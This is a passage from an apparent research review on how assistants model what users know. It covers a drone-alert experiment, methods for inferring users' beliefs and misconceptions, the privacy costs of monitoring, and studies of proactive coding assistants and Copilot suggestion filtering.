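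Fifty-eight participants worked with the planner and 56 with the baseline assistant. The baseline named problems in full, in the order they began, until it had no time for another full alert. It then filled any remaining time with a beep. A full alert took three of a scene's seven time steps, so the baseline could describe only two problems per scene.

In one scene, the briefing covered drone 1's battery, drone 3's wind speed and drone 4's altitude, but not drone 3's distance. The baseline announced "drone 1 battery" and "drone 3 wind speed", then beeped. The planner announced "battery", "drone 3 distance" and "altitude".

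### How many problems people caught

| Share of problems in the briefing | Caught with the planner | Caught with the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 points, not significant |
| About 30% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 11.5 points |
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% | 7.3 points |

People who worked with the planner were better at telling critical values from safe ones. The researchers found no reliable difference in how readily the two groups clicked, so the improvement didn't come just from clicking more. People with the planner also caught problems about half a second sooner in the scenes with little briefing, but the difference in speed was negligible in the well-briefed scenes.

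People using the planner caught about 86 per cent of problems whether the briefing covered many or few. People using the baseline caught 7.9 percentage points more in the well-briefed scenes than in the others. The planner may have made up for poor briefings, but the well-briefed scenes may also have been easier with the baseline for other reasons, since every participant got the same briefing for a given scene. The overall comparison between the two assistants is more reliable because both groups saw all 20 scenes.

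The gain is less certain to carry over to other problems, since everyone saw the same 70. When the researchers compared the assistants problem by problem, the average gain was 7.4 points, with a p-value of 0.041, only just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

### How people completed the short alerts

"Battery" could refer to any of four readings, and "drone 1" to any of six. Choosing at random among the readings that fitted an underspecified alert would have picked a critical one 29.0 per cent of the time, but participants' first click was correct after 92.7 per cent of these alerts. By the end of the scene, they had found a matching problem after 95.3 per cent of underspecified alerts, compared with 97.9 per cent of full ones.

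These figures show that people can act on short alerts, but not that they use prior knowledge to do so. Someone who heard "battery" could have clicked on the lowest of the four battery levels without remembering anything from the briefing. Another analysis gives better evidence. Among the readings that fitted an alert, each step up in a participant's earlier expectations, from "no" to "maybe" or from "maybe" to "yes", raised the odds of a first click by 58 per cent, even after the researchers accounted for the number on the screen. People apparently used both the display and their expectations.

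Having all 24 readings in view probably made short alerts safer. An operator who had to open a separate page for each drone might not check its readings before acting.

The short, underspecified alerts took 1.15 seconds less to speak on average. After the alert ended, people took 0.62 seconds longer to find the problem because they had to work out what the alert meant. This offset about half of the time saved, and people still found the problem 0.52 seconds sooner, counting from the start of the alert.

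Some of that half-second may be due to the briefing. The planner mostly shortened alerts about problems the briefing had covered, and people may find those problems faster however the alert is worded. For example, people responded faster to the baseline's full alerts than to the planner's full alerts, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether the briefing had covered the problem. A fair test of wording would use short and full alerts for the same problems.

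A short alert can also point to several problems at once, though less reliably. When two critical readings fitted an alert, people found both 70 per cent of the time. When three fitted, people found 2.18 of them on average, or 72.7 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent of the problems named in full alerts. If missing any of the three would be dangerous, the assistant should name each one when it has time.

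### Where the benefit came from

The planner's main advantage was telling people about problems they weren't expecting. It announced 94.1 per cent of the problems that the briefings had left out, compared with 38.3 per cent for the baseline. It announced fewer of the problems that the briefings had covered, 55.4 per cent compared with the baseline's 75.0 per cent. About a quarter of the baseline's full alerts named a problem the participant had already clicked on, compared with 6.2 per cent of the planner's.

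The baseline did especially badly on problems that began late. Six of the 70 problems started at the fourth or fifth time step, too late for the baseline, which announced none of them. People caught these six 47.3 per cent of the time with the baseline and 89.5 per cent of the time with the planner, which announced five. This 42.2-point difference accounts for about 3.6 points, or half, of the overall gain.

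Short wording seems to explain much less of the gain. In seven of the ten scenes with little briefing, every alert the planner spoke named both the drone and the problem. The planner still did better than the baseline in these scenes because it skipped problems that participants already knew about. Of its 21 underspecified alerts, 15 came in the well-briefed scenes, where its advantage was small and not statistically significant.

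Judging by the published alert schedules, a simpler assistant that always used full alerts but left out everything in the briefing would have had time to announce 29 of the 34 unexpected problems, compared with 32 for the planner and 13 for the baseline. It would still need a user model, but it wouldn't need to predict how people interpret ambiguous words.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that the two assistants differed in what they mentioned, when, and in how much detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of brevity. A third group with the simpler assistant would help. For now, the results are better evidence for tracking what users know than for shortening what an assistant tells them.

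### Why the simulations predicted the opposite

In simulations, Das and colleagues had found that modelling the user's beliefs helped most when the user already knew about many of the critical properties. They preregistered the same prediction for people, but the planner's advantage was larger in the scenes with little briefing.

One likely reason is that the two studies used different baselines. The simulations compared the full planner with simpler planners, which also chose messages for their effect on the user's beliefs. The experiment's baseline went through problems in the order they began, which is a poor strategy when most of them are unexpected. It left 15 unexpected problems unannounced in the scenes with little briefing, but only six in the well-briefed scenes. The planner therefore had more room to improve on it when people knew less.

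The simulations and the experiment also measured success differently. The planner scored higher in the simulations if it finished an alert one step sooner, while the experiment counted a problem as caught even if the participant clicked on it several seconds late. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the separate measure of speed showed no clear benefit in the well-briefed scenes either.

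### Acting correctly without remembering

The planner chooses its messages to make people's beliefs more accurate, so the researchers expected participants to understand the scene better afterwards. They found no reliable improvement. The average error in the final grids was about 0.29 on a scale where 0 is perfect, and it was 0.02 lower with the planner. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 lower to 0.05 higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The measure also covers only values that became critical, so someone who marked every value "yes" would have had no error.

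Participants may have understood each problem when they clicked on it and then forgotten it. One wrote that the task was so demanding that "I was not committing things to memory." Alternatively, they may never have formed a picture of the whole scene, because they could respond to each alert separately. Das and colleagues suggest asking people about a problem right after they click on it and again at the end of the scene, to help separate the two explanations.

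Other experiments have found that help with a task can improve performance while weakening memory. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) asked people to copy arrangements of 12 pictures from one window to another, with only one window visible at a time. Half had to wait two seconds whenever they reopened the original. Those who had to wait looked at the original less often and did worse at copying, but they remembered the pictures better in a surprise test. Operators who can rely on further alerts may likewise make less effort to remember earlier ones.

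The comparison is limited because both drone assistants offered this kind of help. Grinschgl and colleagues also found that people who had to keep looking at the original could avoid almost all of the memory loss if they knew a test was coming. The drone participants knew they had to fill in the grid after every scene, but they had little time to memorise anything. Their answers improved with practice. Over the 20 scenes, the average error fell by about 0.21 with the planner and 0.13 with the baseline, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

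Poor memory may do little harm if each problem is over once the operator has dealt with it. It matters more if she has to brief the next shift, explain an accident or notice that three faults have the same cause. An assistant could help by keeping a written list of problems and showing it when she has time. To judge whether it supports this kind of work, designers would have to test what people understand afterwards as well as what they click on.

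### Helpful, but no more trusted

Participants rated the planner helpful in 92.9 per cent of scenes and the baseline in 83.8 per cent. The baseline's ratings fell during the session, while the planner's stayed about the same. Participants reported no more mental demand or frustration with the planner than with the baseline, although the researchers had suspected that working out what alerts meant would feel tiring or frustrating.

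They didn't trust the planner more or consider it more competent, either. People who thought AI tools were generally good communicators rated their assistant's competence higher than the others did, whichever assistant they used (5.71 on average compared with 4.95). People who used the planner agreed more strongly that it had told them what they needed to know, but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of questions.

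Some participants liked having something to work out, and one said it gave them a sense of accomplishment. Another complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". A designer could accommodate both by letting users ask for full alerts, though this would leave less time for other problems.

### Do people read less into a machine's words?

An earlier experiment gave reason to doubt that people would infer anything a machine's messages left unsaid. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) had 40 people play a version of the game with the blue square and blue circle. The speaker in this version had no word for "square", so "red" implied a red square, because a helpful speaker would have called a red circle "circle".

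Participants were told that the messages came from ChatGPT, and they divided 100 points among the objects to show what they thought the speaker meant. On average, they gave the intended object 60.4 points. In an earlier study, other participants gave it 70.8 when they believed the speaker was an adult and 56.8 when they believed the speaker was a four-year-old. A purely literal listener would give it 50. But when the researchers explained the reasoning and asked whether ChatGPT was capable of it, the average rating was 4.05 out of 5.

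Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may think ChatGPT can choose the most helpful word without expecting it to do so. They also mention the simpler possibility that some participants didn't see the trick until the questionnaire explained it. Other differences between the groups may also have affected the result, because the data on adult and child speakers came from an earlier study. Still, *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment that provides some evidence of the same tendency. Puns produced a smaller brain response when people thought they came from an artificial partner than when people thought they came from a human.

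The drone results are consistent with this. The researchers told participants that the assistant was there to help them and had received the same briefing, whereas Mayn and colleagues told people only that ChatGPT had generated the messages. The drone task also required a simpler inference. Participants could understand "battery" from the briefing and a glance at the screen, without considering why the assistant hadn't used another word. This would work even if they thought the assistant was uncooperative.

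The drone experiment had no group that believed the alerts came from a person, so it can't show whether people would have understood a human speaker better. It does show that people can work out what a machine's short alerts leave out when the context makes the meaning fairly easy to find. Relying on users to draw conclusions from an assistant's choice of words is riskier.

### What happens if the user model is wrong

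The planner had an unusually accurate user model because the researchers controlled the briefings. Even so, participants' answers before the scenes showed that they had retained the briefing in only 88.0 per cent of the well-briefed trials and 93.6 per cent of the others. A working assistant has to estimate what its user knows, so it would probably be wrong more often.

As in the simulations, the planner had information about what would happen next. The researchers prepared its alerts for each scene in advance and played the same ones to everyone in the group, so it never had to respond to a participant's clicks. All its alerts were true, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a false one.

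If an assistant often leaves out things its user doesn't know, she may lose confidence in its short messages. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues tested 96 people in a similar game with two partners. One partner chose words helpfully, while the other picked a true word at random. After each round, participants saw which object their partner had meant. They became more confident in their interpretations with the helpful partner and less confident with the other, but they mostly kept interpreting ambiguous messages the same way.

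Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, reports a similar result from a game in which people built structures from written instructions. The builders became less sure of their interpretations when the writer sometimes left out details they couldn't infer. Participants in the drone experiment had little reason to lose confidence, because they got no feedback on their clicks and the planner based its omissions on what they had just read. Das and colleagues propose a follow-up that varies the user model's accuracy, to find out how wrong it can be before people can no longer work out what short alerts mean.

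## Working out what a user believes from what they do and ask

Das and colleagues gave their drone planner a model of its user, but an assistant in actual use would have to infer what people know from how they behave. Several recent systems try to do this, using what a person could have seen, how they act and what they ask for.

### What a person could have seen

The simplest assumption is that people believe whatever they last saw. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate where a person thinks the objects in her home are. The robot keeps two maps, one of where it has detected each object and one of where she probably thinks each object is. When she comes into view, the robot estimates which way she is facing from her hips and shoulders, because head direction is hard to judge from across a room. It also guesses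 her route since it last saw her. It then works out which objects were in her field of view with no wall in the way, and copies their locations from the first map to the second.

The researchers tested this in a simulated house. A person leaves the house tidy, most of the objects move while she is out, and she returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute with the robot behind her. On average, the robot misjudged where she thought an object was by 0.36 metres. More than a third of this error came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved. Giving the robot perfect information about the objects and the person's movements didn't reduce the error.

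A real person would be harder to model because she may, for example, walk past her keys at home without noticing them. The simulated person notices everything in view and interprets it just as the robot does, so the test shows only that the robot can work out what was in front of her.

The robot also has to decide which of her errors to mention. It lists every object that is far from anywhere she would expect an object of that type, and a language model picks those relevant to what she wants to do, such as cooking a meal. When the model considered one object at a time and reasoned step by step, 77 per cent of the objects it picked were relevant (its precision), but it picked only 41 per cent of the relevant ones (its recall). When it considered the whole list at once, recall rose to 86 per cent and precision fell to 56 per cent. Random choices had a precision of 8 per cent.

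Kolb and colleagues prefer the more precise version because they expect people would rather get fewer tips than wrong ones. That is reasonable for a missing frying pan, but less so for the factory robot they propose as future work, which would warn workers about hazards they hadn't noticed. The figures also measure only whether an object was useful for the activity, not whether the person was wrong about it.

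A user's eye movements could show which readings on a screen she has checked. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained an assistant that highlights readings on a drone operator's display. During training, a model of human gaze predicts which reading a simulated operator will look at next. Her belief about that reading becomes correct, while her other beliefs stay the same and go out of date. The assistant loses points for her false beliefs and 500 points for each highlight at each step.

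A small error in the gaze model can change what the assistant does. Each step in which the operator believes a failed rotor still works loses 100 points. If a one-step highlight is certain to catch her eye, it is worthwhile when it corrects that belief more than five steps sooner than she would have herself. If the gaze model gives the highlight only a 50 per cent chance of catching her eye, the correction has to come more than ten steps sooner. An assistant that underestimates this chance will therefore leave failed rotors unhighlighted, and one that overestimates it will distract her.

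Klößner and colleagues found that their assistant sometimes failed to highlight critical readings. It did better when a drone was in dangerous wind and its rotor had just recovered. The assistant highlighted the rotor, then removed the highlight after the simulated operator had looked at the wind reading and then the rotor. It didn't highlight the wind, which was still dangerous. Leaving the wind unhighlighted saves the operator's attention if she took in what she saw. The team hasn't yet tested the assistant on people, who can look straight at a number without registering it.

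### What her mistakes reveal

A person can see everything relevant and still misunderstand the task. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents SENSEI, a system that infers such misunderstandings from people's actions. In the paper's example, a novice cook puts a raw egg in the microwave to boil it. An assistant could tell her to use a pot, which solves the immediate problem. If it instead explains that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell, she will also know to pierce a potato before microwaving it.

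Model reconciliation starts with a known user model and looks for corrections that make a plan look right to the user, whereas SENSEI must first find out what is wrong with the user's model. It has an expert's knowledge of the task, divided into components such as how to open a can, what a metal brush does to a pan and which jar contains salt. It also has an expert's sequence of actions to compare with the user's.

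In the first stage, a neural network estimates, for each component, the probability that the user has it wrong, given how her actions differ from the expert's. It repeats this after every action and flags any component with a probability above 0.5. In the second stage, another network rewrites each flagged component as the user probably understands it, for example with the salt and sugar swapped. Components without a flag stay as they are, so the system corrects only the flagged ones.

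The researchers trained SENSEI on simulated users with one misconception each. To prepare it for users with several, they blended the numerical summaries of two users' actions and trained the first network to find both misconceptions. Without this step, the share of misconceptions it identified correctly in a simulated breakfast task fell from 76 to 22 per cent.

They compared SENSEI with several baselines on simulated users. These are the results for a soup-cooking task:

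| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SENSEI | 82.8% | 64.6% |
| Guessing among components that were wrong in the training data | 92.5% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.2, without special training | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| A single network for both stages | 3.6% | 2.3% |

Guessing found so many misconceptions because they only ever involved 7 of the task's 51 components. Part of SENSEI's advantage over GPT-5.2 therefore comes from having learned which mistakes to expect. GPT-5.2 also had to express each misconception in formal planning code. When the researchers accepted correct explanations in ordinary language, GPT-5.2's recall rose to 21.5 per cent, still far below SENSEI's.

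Twenty people then played a version of the soup-cooking task. The researchers withheld two facts from each person, such as that a locked door opens with the A key or that tomatoes need careful handling. After one attempt, participants read SENSEI's tips and tried again. The system identified 90 per cent of the missing facts, with a precision of 56 per cent. The overlap between participants' actions and the expert's rose from 0.74 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

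The paper describes the 90 per cent as misconceptions corrected, but the figure counts correct diagnoses and doesn't measure what people learned. The change in people's actions suggests they learned something. However, no group tried the task twice without tips, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also didn't test any of the simulation baselines on people.

A printed list of all the tips would have been a strong alternative to SENSEI. The study had six possible misconceptions and a prewritten tip for each, so the list would have covered every missing fact with a precision of 33 per cent. SENSEI missed a tenth of those facts but showed fewer unnecessary tips. Participants still counted an average of 1.6 unhelpful tips each, along with 1.9 helpful ones. They rated the tips 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness and 2.3 for annoyance. A list would be less practical in a task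 with hundreds of possible misconceptions, but the study doesn't show how well SENSEI would do there.

Designers can reduce unnecessary tips by requiring more evidence. In the soup simulation, requiring a probability above 0.6 for two actions in a row raised precision from 65 to 81 per cent but lowered recall from 83 to 76 per cent. SENSEI still treats the expert's way as the right one, so someone who takes the long route to the tomatoes because she prefers it may get a tip about a door she already knows how to open.

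### Forgetting

Odd behaviour can also come from forgetting. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulate a person who has to look at an object in a side room, remember it and walk to the matching one of two exits. At each step, she has some probability of forgetting what she saw. If that probability is 0, she looks once and goes straight to the exit. If it is 0.7, she turns back to check again, and if it is 1, she guesses without looking.

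An observer can use these patterns to infer a person's forgetting rate and memories. The researchers' method simulates what many possible rates and memories would lead her to believe and do, and gives more weight to those that predict her actual moves. After 100 steps, its estimate of the forgetting rate was off by less than 0.01 on average. In one run, however, it was slow to distinguish a rate of 0.4 from 0.6, because both lead to similar actions.

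An assistant that used these estimates learned to adapt its help. It usually gave no help to users with good memories, gave moderately forgetful ones more reminders of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful which way to go, since they would probably forget a reminder before they could use it. This goes beyond the drone planner, whose modelled operators never forget. But Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated users who forgot in exactly the way the method assumed, so the estimates would probably be less accurate for real people.

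### What a request takes for granted

A request can reveal a false belief even before the user acts on it. Suppose a programmer gets an error because Python can't find a package. She concludes that the package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. She already has the package, but her program is running in a different Python environment, a separate setup with its own packages, so repeating the installation won't fix the error. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether language models recognise such beliefs and take them into account.

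The test has 390 scenarios about software, culture, education and personal preferences, each with a user whose request is based on a false belief. The researchers first asked each model, in separate conversations, to identify the user's belief and to give a solution. They then asked it to infer the user's belief and background and use both in its solution. The table shows the percentage of checklist points each model earned, averaged over the four subjects.

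| Model | Belief | Solution | Solution using the inferred belief | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.0 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26.2 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

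Every model scored higher on inferring the user's belief than on its solution, but the two checklists may differ in difficulty. The third column of scores is better evidence that models fail to use what they can infer. With the same information, GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher when it had to infer the user's belief and background first. Asking it to reason step by step, without mentioning beliefs, raised its score by less than two points.

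Ruan and colleagues also gave models direct descriptions of the user's beliefs and background. Correct descriptions generally improved solutions, while descriptions taken from other scenarios made them worse on average. The ten turns of history helped most, but they contained clues to the real problem as well as to the user's beliefs.

Some of the improvement may come from the instruction itself, since asking a model to consider what the user believes hints that the belief may be false. Every user in the test is mistaken, so the test doesn't penalize a model for doubting every request. SENSEI's unhelpful tips show that this kind of error matters in practice. The six models also don't include the strongest ones available in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

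Flawed requests are common in real work. The researchers had software experts examine 100 real conversations with coding agents, and the experts judged that 47 began with instructions that were incomplete, incorrect or both. They attributed 42 of these to the user's limited view of the project or to the user's preferences and assumptions. The agent followed the instructions in 22 of the 47 cases, asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken framing in 16, and recognised the problem and acted on it in only 9. The sample left out conversations of eight turns or fewer, which may have included more requests that were right the first time.

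A coding agent can sometimes check the facts instead of guessing what the user believes. In the package example, looking up the active environment would reveal the fault whatever the programmer thought. Her belief still matters when the agent replies, because if it switches environments without explaining why, she may reinstall the package the next time she sees the error.

### When the estimate is wrong

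The belief-update formula from the drone planner shows roughly how much harm a wrong user model can do. Suppose drone 1's battery is critical, and the operator thinks the probability of this is 0.5. The assistant estimates that she expects trouble with drone 1 in particular, and predicts that she will give it 70 per cent of her attention when she hears "battery". Her belief should then rise to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If she has no idea which of the four drones is meant, she gives drone 1 only a quarter of her attention, and her belief rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

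The error also affects what the assistant says next. The assistant has recorded her belief as 0.85, so it calculates that naming the drone would raise that belief by only 0.15, when the real increase would be 0.375. It may then move on to another problem and leave her unsure about this one.

The assistant can guard against this by speaking more fully when it is unsure of its user model. Suppose, as before, that a short battery alert lets an unexpected wind alert start one step sooner, a gain of 0.9. Over four steps, the operator's remaining doubt about the battery subtracts 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 if the user model is right and 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 if it is wrong. If q is the probability that the model is right, the short alert is worthwhile when:

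0.9 > 0.6 × q + 1.5 × (1 − q)

So q must be above two-thirds. If the assistant is less confident than that, it should say "drone 1 battery". If no other alert is waiting, it should name the drone however confident it is, because saving a step gains nothing.

This rule works only if the assistant's confidence is realistic. An assistant that has little information about its user can still be safe if it treats its estimates as uncertain and names things in full, but one that is confident and wrong will leave out what the user needs. Das and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment that would vary the assistant's confidence separately from the user model's accuracy.

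Asking the user is another way to reduce uncertainty, but a question about a single fact can take longer than stating it. "Do you know about drone 1's battery?" is longer than "drone 1 battery" and gives the operator almost as much information. Questions such as "Have you read the briefing?" are more useful, because the answer will affect many later messages, and it helps if the operator has time to answer before the work begins. Researchers measure situation awareness (how accurately people understand what is happening) by pausing a task and questioning people about it. Kolb and colleagues argue that robots in real use need a less intrusive method.

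A question also has to be about the false belief. If the coding agent asks which version of the package to reinstall, the programmer can answer correctly and still be wrong about the cause of the error. Asking which environment she is using gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

### The privacy cost of a better estimate

An assistant can often estimate a user's beliefs more accurately by monitoring her more closely. The household robot follows a person from room to room with a camera, and the nine activities in its test include taking a shower. Kolb and colleagues consider this less intrusive than having her wear gaze-tracking glasses or a headset that records brain activity. They also chose a language model small enough to run locally, partly for privacy. Running the model locally can keep information about her home from an outside company, but not from whoever controls the robot, who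 may be a relative or an employer.

A system's inferences can be more sensitive than the data it records. If the method for estimating forgetting worked on real people, a reminder assistant could also detect signs of dementia, whether or not the user wanted to know. At work, a log of what an operator probably missed could help a manager blame her for an accident, even though the log would contain only estimates. Hiranaka and colleagues say that systems like SENSEI should support people and not act as autonomous evaluators, partly because they can infer misconceptions that people don't have.

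Designers can limit what the assistant keeps. The household robot stores its estimate of a person's beliefs as a list of objects and locations, so it could delete the images after updating the list, and delete the list when the task is over. It could also let the person see and correct the list, which would make the estimate more accurate. But because the list's format is simple, other software could easily use it for purposes the person hadn't agreed to.

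A user could also choose less monitoring and accept longer messages. A drone operator who didn't want the assistant to track her eyes would lose about a second whenever it named a problem in full, plus the time it spent telling her about problems she already knew about.

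## Language-model assistants that offer help unasked

A language-model assistant can volunteer help without calculating what the user believes or how much an interruption would disrupt her. Its developers give the model a record of what she is doing and a prompt that describes when to help. The model writes either nothing or a suggestion, which she can accept, reject or ignore. Often the model runs only after a simple trigger, such as a timer or an error message. Much of the research on these assistants is about programming, where software can read the user's work and test it.

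Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, propose a more explicit rule for coding agents, based on the same idea as the value-of-alert formula in Priorities. At each moment the agent would notify the developer, ask her a question, draft a change or stay silent, whichever has the highest expected usefulness minus the disruption to her. In their example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its software interface in two weeks. The agent should stay silent while the developer is dealing with an unrelated incident and her tests still pass, then notify her once she is editing the checkout code and the tests show warnings about the old interface.

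A prompt can ask for the same judgement without specifying how to make it. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell a phone assistant that proposing a task after every user action will annoy the user. They add, "Consider this as an optimization problem that you have to solve." The prompt gives no figures for the annoyance or the benefit of helping, so developers can't look up how the model weighs them and can adjust the balance only by rewording the prompt and seeing what changes.

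### Programming with an assistant that speaks first

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, tested an assistant that shows suggestions in a chat panel next to the code. GPT-4o reads the code and earlier messages and writes up to three suggestions, each with a one-line summary that the user can expand. Fixed rules control the timing. The assistant waits until the user has been idle for 5 seconds and at least 20 seconds have passed since the last suggestion, but it responds immediately if the user's program produces an error.

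Sixty-five students each programmed for 20 minutes with one of three versions of this assistant and for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant.

| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the edited code | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

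The frequent version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed five at a time. Participants called it distracting and annoying, and one preferred the ordinary chat "because it didn't interrupt what I was doing". They still passed about as many extra tests with the frequent version as with the preview version, so a designer who looked only at test results would have missed the problem.

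The ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the participants' code, and one participant called it "pretty useless" for that reason. Some or all of the productivity gain may therefore come from giving the model access to the code. A chat assistant that could see the code but waited for questions would have been a better comparison.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a programming assistant, all with the same model and editor. The first waited for requests. The second sent messages and edited code unasked. The third also showed a cursor where it was working and kept its conversations next to the relevant lines. Eighteen computer science students each completed one task with each version. Tasks took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions, although several students felt more efficient when the assistant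 took the initiative.

Participants took 34.5 seconds to interpret a response they had asked for, compared with about 19 seconds when the assistant could offer help unasked. But they found the assistants that offered help unasked more disruptive, rating disruption on a seven-point scale at 1.6 for the version that waited, 4.6 for the one that acted without showing its cursor and 3.8 for the one that showed it. Pu and colleagues credit the cursor and the organised conversations with reducing disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically significant.

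Half of the participants came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it. One noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and others worried about having to maintain code they didn't fully understand.

### A pause can mean hard thinking

Participants in Pu and colleagues' study responded better when the assistant intervened after they had changed several lines or run the program than when it intervened after a pause in typing. They said that when they stopped typing for a while, they were usually working through a problem and wanted to try it themselves first. Pu and colleagues had expected a pause to be a good time to offer help, and Lumière, the 1998 prototype for Excel, had also treated a sudden pause as a sign of difficulty. Across all triggers, participants engaged with 53 per cent of the assistant's 398 interventions, ignored or missed 35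 per cent and found 12 per cent disruptive.

Chen and colleagues' assistant also offered help during pauses, and most people liked the versions that did so less often. The difference may come from how much attention each assistant required. A one-line summary in a side panel is easy to leave for later, but an assistant that edits the code can change the lines the programmer is thinking about.

Professional developers also preferred offers of help at some moments over others. The software company JetBrains added an experimental assistant called ProAIDE to its Fleet code editor. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 15 developers used it for five days on their own work. ProAIDE offered help when a developer gave the editor's AI an ambiguous request, declined an AI edit, or made a commit (saved a finished set of changes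 to the project's history). It first showed a small notice, and the developer could open or dismiss the suggestion.

Developers opened 52 per cent of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46 per cent of the 35 that followed an ambiguous request. After a declined edit, they opened 31 per cent of 39 offers and dismissed 62 per cent. One participant said that these offers felt "like advertisement", even though declining an edit might suggest that the developer still needs help. The trial is stronger evidence against interrupting after a declined edit than for preferring commits to ambiguous requests, because the rates for commits and ambiguous requests are close and few offers followed an ambiguous request.

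Participants did not necessarily trust the suggestions they opened. Only 27 per cent rated the suggestions reliable, and one complained that the assistant merely summarised the changes in a commit and presented the summary as advice. Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took 45 seconds to interpret volunteered suggestions and 101 seconds to interpret ones they had asked for. They measured this only when a developer went on to accept or copy the code, and developers may ask for help with harder problems than an assistant raises by itself, so good timing may explain little of the difference.

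Engagement rates stayed steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the offers after commits remained useful. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8, and those who stopped may have found the offers least useful.

### Hiding suggestions that the programmer would reject

Code completion offers help far more often than a chat assistant. GitHub Copilot, for example, shows grey text at the cursor when a programmer pauses, and she can accept it with a keystroke or keep typing. Reading the text takes time even when she rejects it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, calculate when the reading is worthwhile. If a rejected suggestion leaves her with the same code to write as before, their calculation simplifies to:

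expected time saved = p × (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion) − reading time − waiting time

Here p is the probability that she accepts the suggestion. Suppose it appears instantly, and she would need 4 seconds to read it, 10 seconds to edit it if she accepts, and 30 seconds to write the code herself. The expected saving from showing the suggestion is 20p − 4 seconds, so Copilot should show it only if p is above 0.2.

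The researchers couldn't estimate most of these quantities. Their best model of reading time explained only 13 per cent of its variation. They therefore predicted only p and hid suggestions when p fell below a fixed threshold. One model uses the existing code and the programmer's recent actions, and can sometimes rule out a suggestion before Copilot generates it. Otherwise, a second model evaluates the suggestion itself.

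Mozannar and colleagues applied this method to logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. At a cautious setting, it would have hidden 25 per cent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95 per cent of those. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9 per cent, of which programmers had rejected 91.3 per cent.

The aggressive setting would have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted. Programmers accepted only 22.5 per cent of all suggestions. They had accepted 8.7 per cent of the hidden ones, which is 4.6 per cent of all suggestions. The acceptance rate for the suggestions still shown would be (22.5 − 4.6) / 47.1, or 38 per cent. The paper gives 45.6 per cent because its formula removes 4.6 per cent of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6 per cent of all suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues say that they expect their figure to be too high. They also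 report that GitHub has since added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a later filter that ran during real work. It used signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, but not the text of the code, to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion, and it blocked the suggestion if the predicted probability was 10 per cent or less. Among nine regular users at a university research centre, the filter blocked 35 per cent of suggestions. The users accepted 34.2 per cent of the rest, up from 18.4 per cent of suggestions before the filter.

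Filtering can't explain this whole increase. If people had been as receptive as before, they would have accepted about 403 of the 2,190 suggestions due in the second period. The filter let 1,422 through, so even if it had kept all 403, the acceptance rate would have risen only to 28 per cent. People accepted 486. They may have had easier tasks, become used to the tool or paid more attention to suggestions once there were fewer of them. Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods without random assignment, so they can't separate these explanations.

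The strongest predictor in their model was how often the person had recently accepted suggestions. Someone who rejects several in a row could therefore see fewer, and have fewer chances to show that she has become receptive again. Occasionally showing her a suggestion even when the model predicts she is unlikely to accept it would let the filter detect the change.

Logs also record only part of what the programmer is doing. In earlier work by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each suggestion, such as checking it or thinking about something else. A model that used these labels predicted with 84 per cent accuracy whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, compared with 62 per cent without them.

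### Why the most acceptable suggestion can be the wrong one

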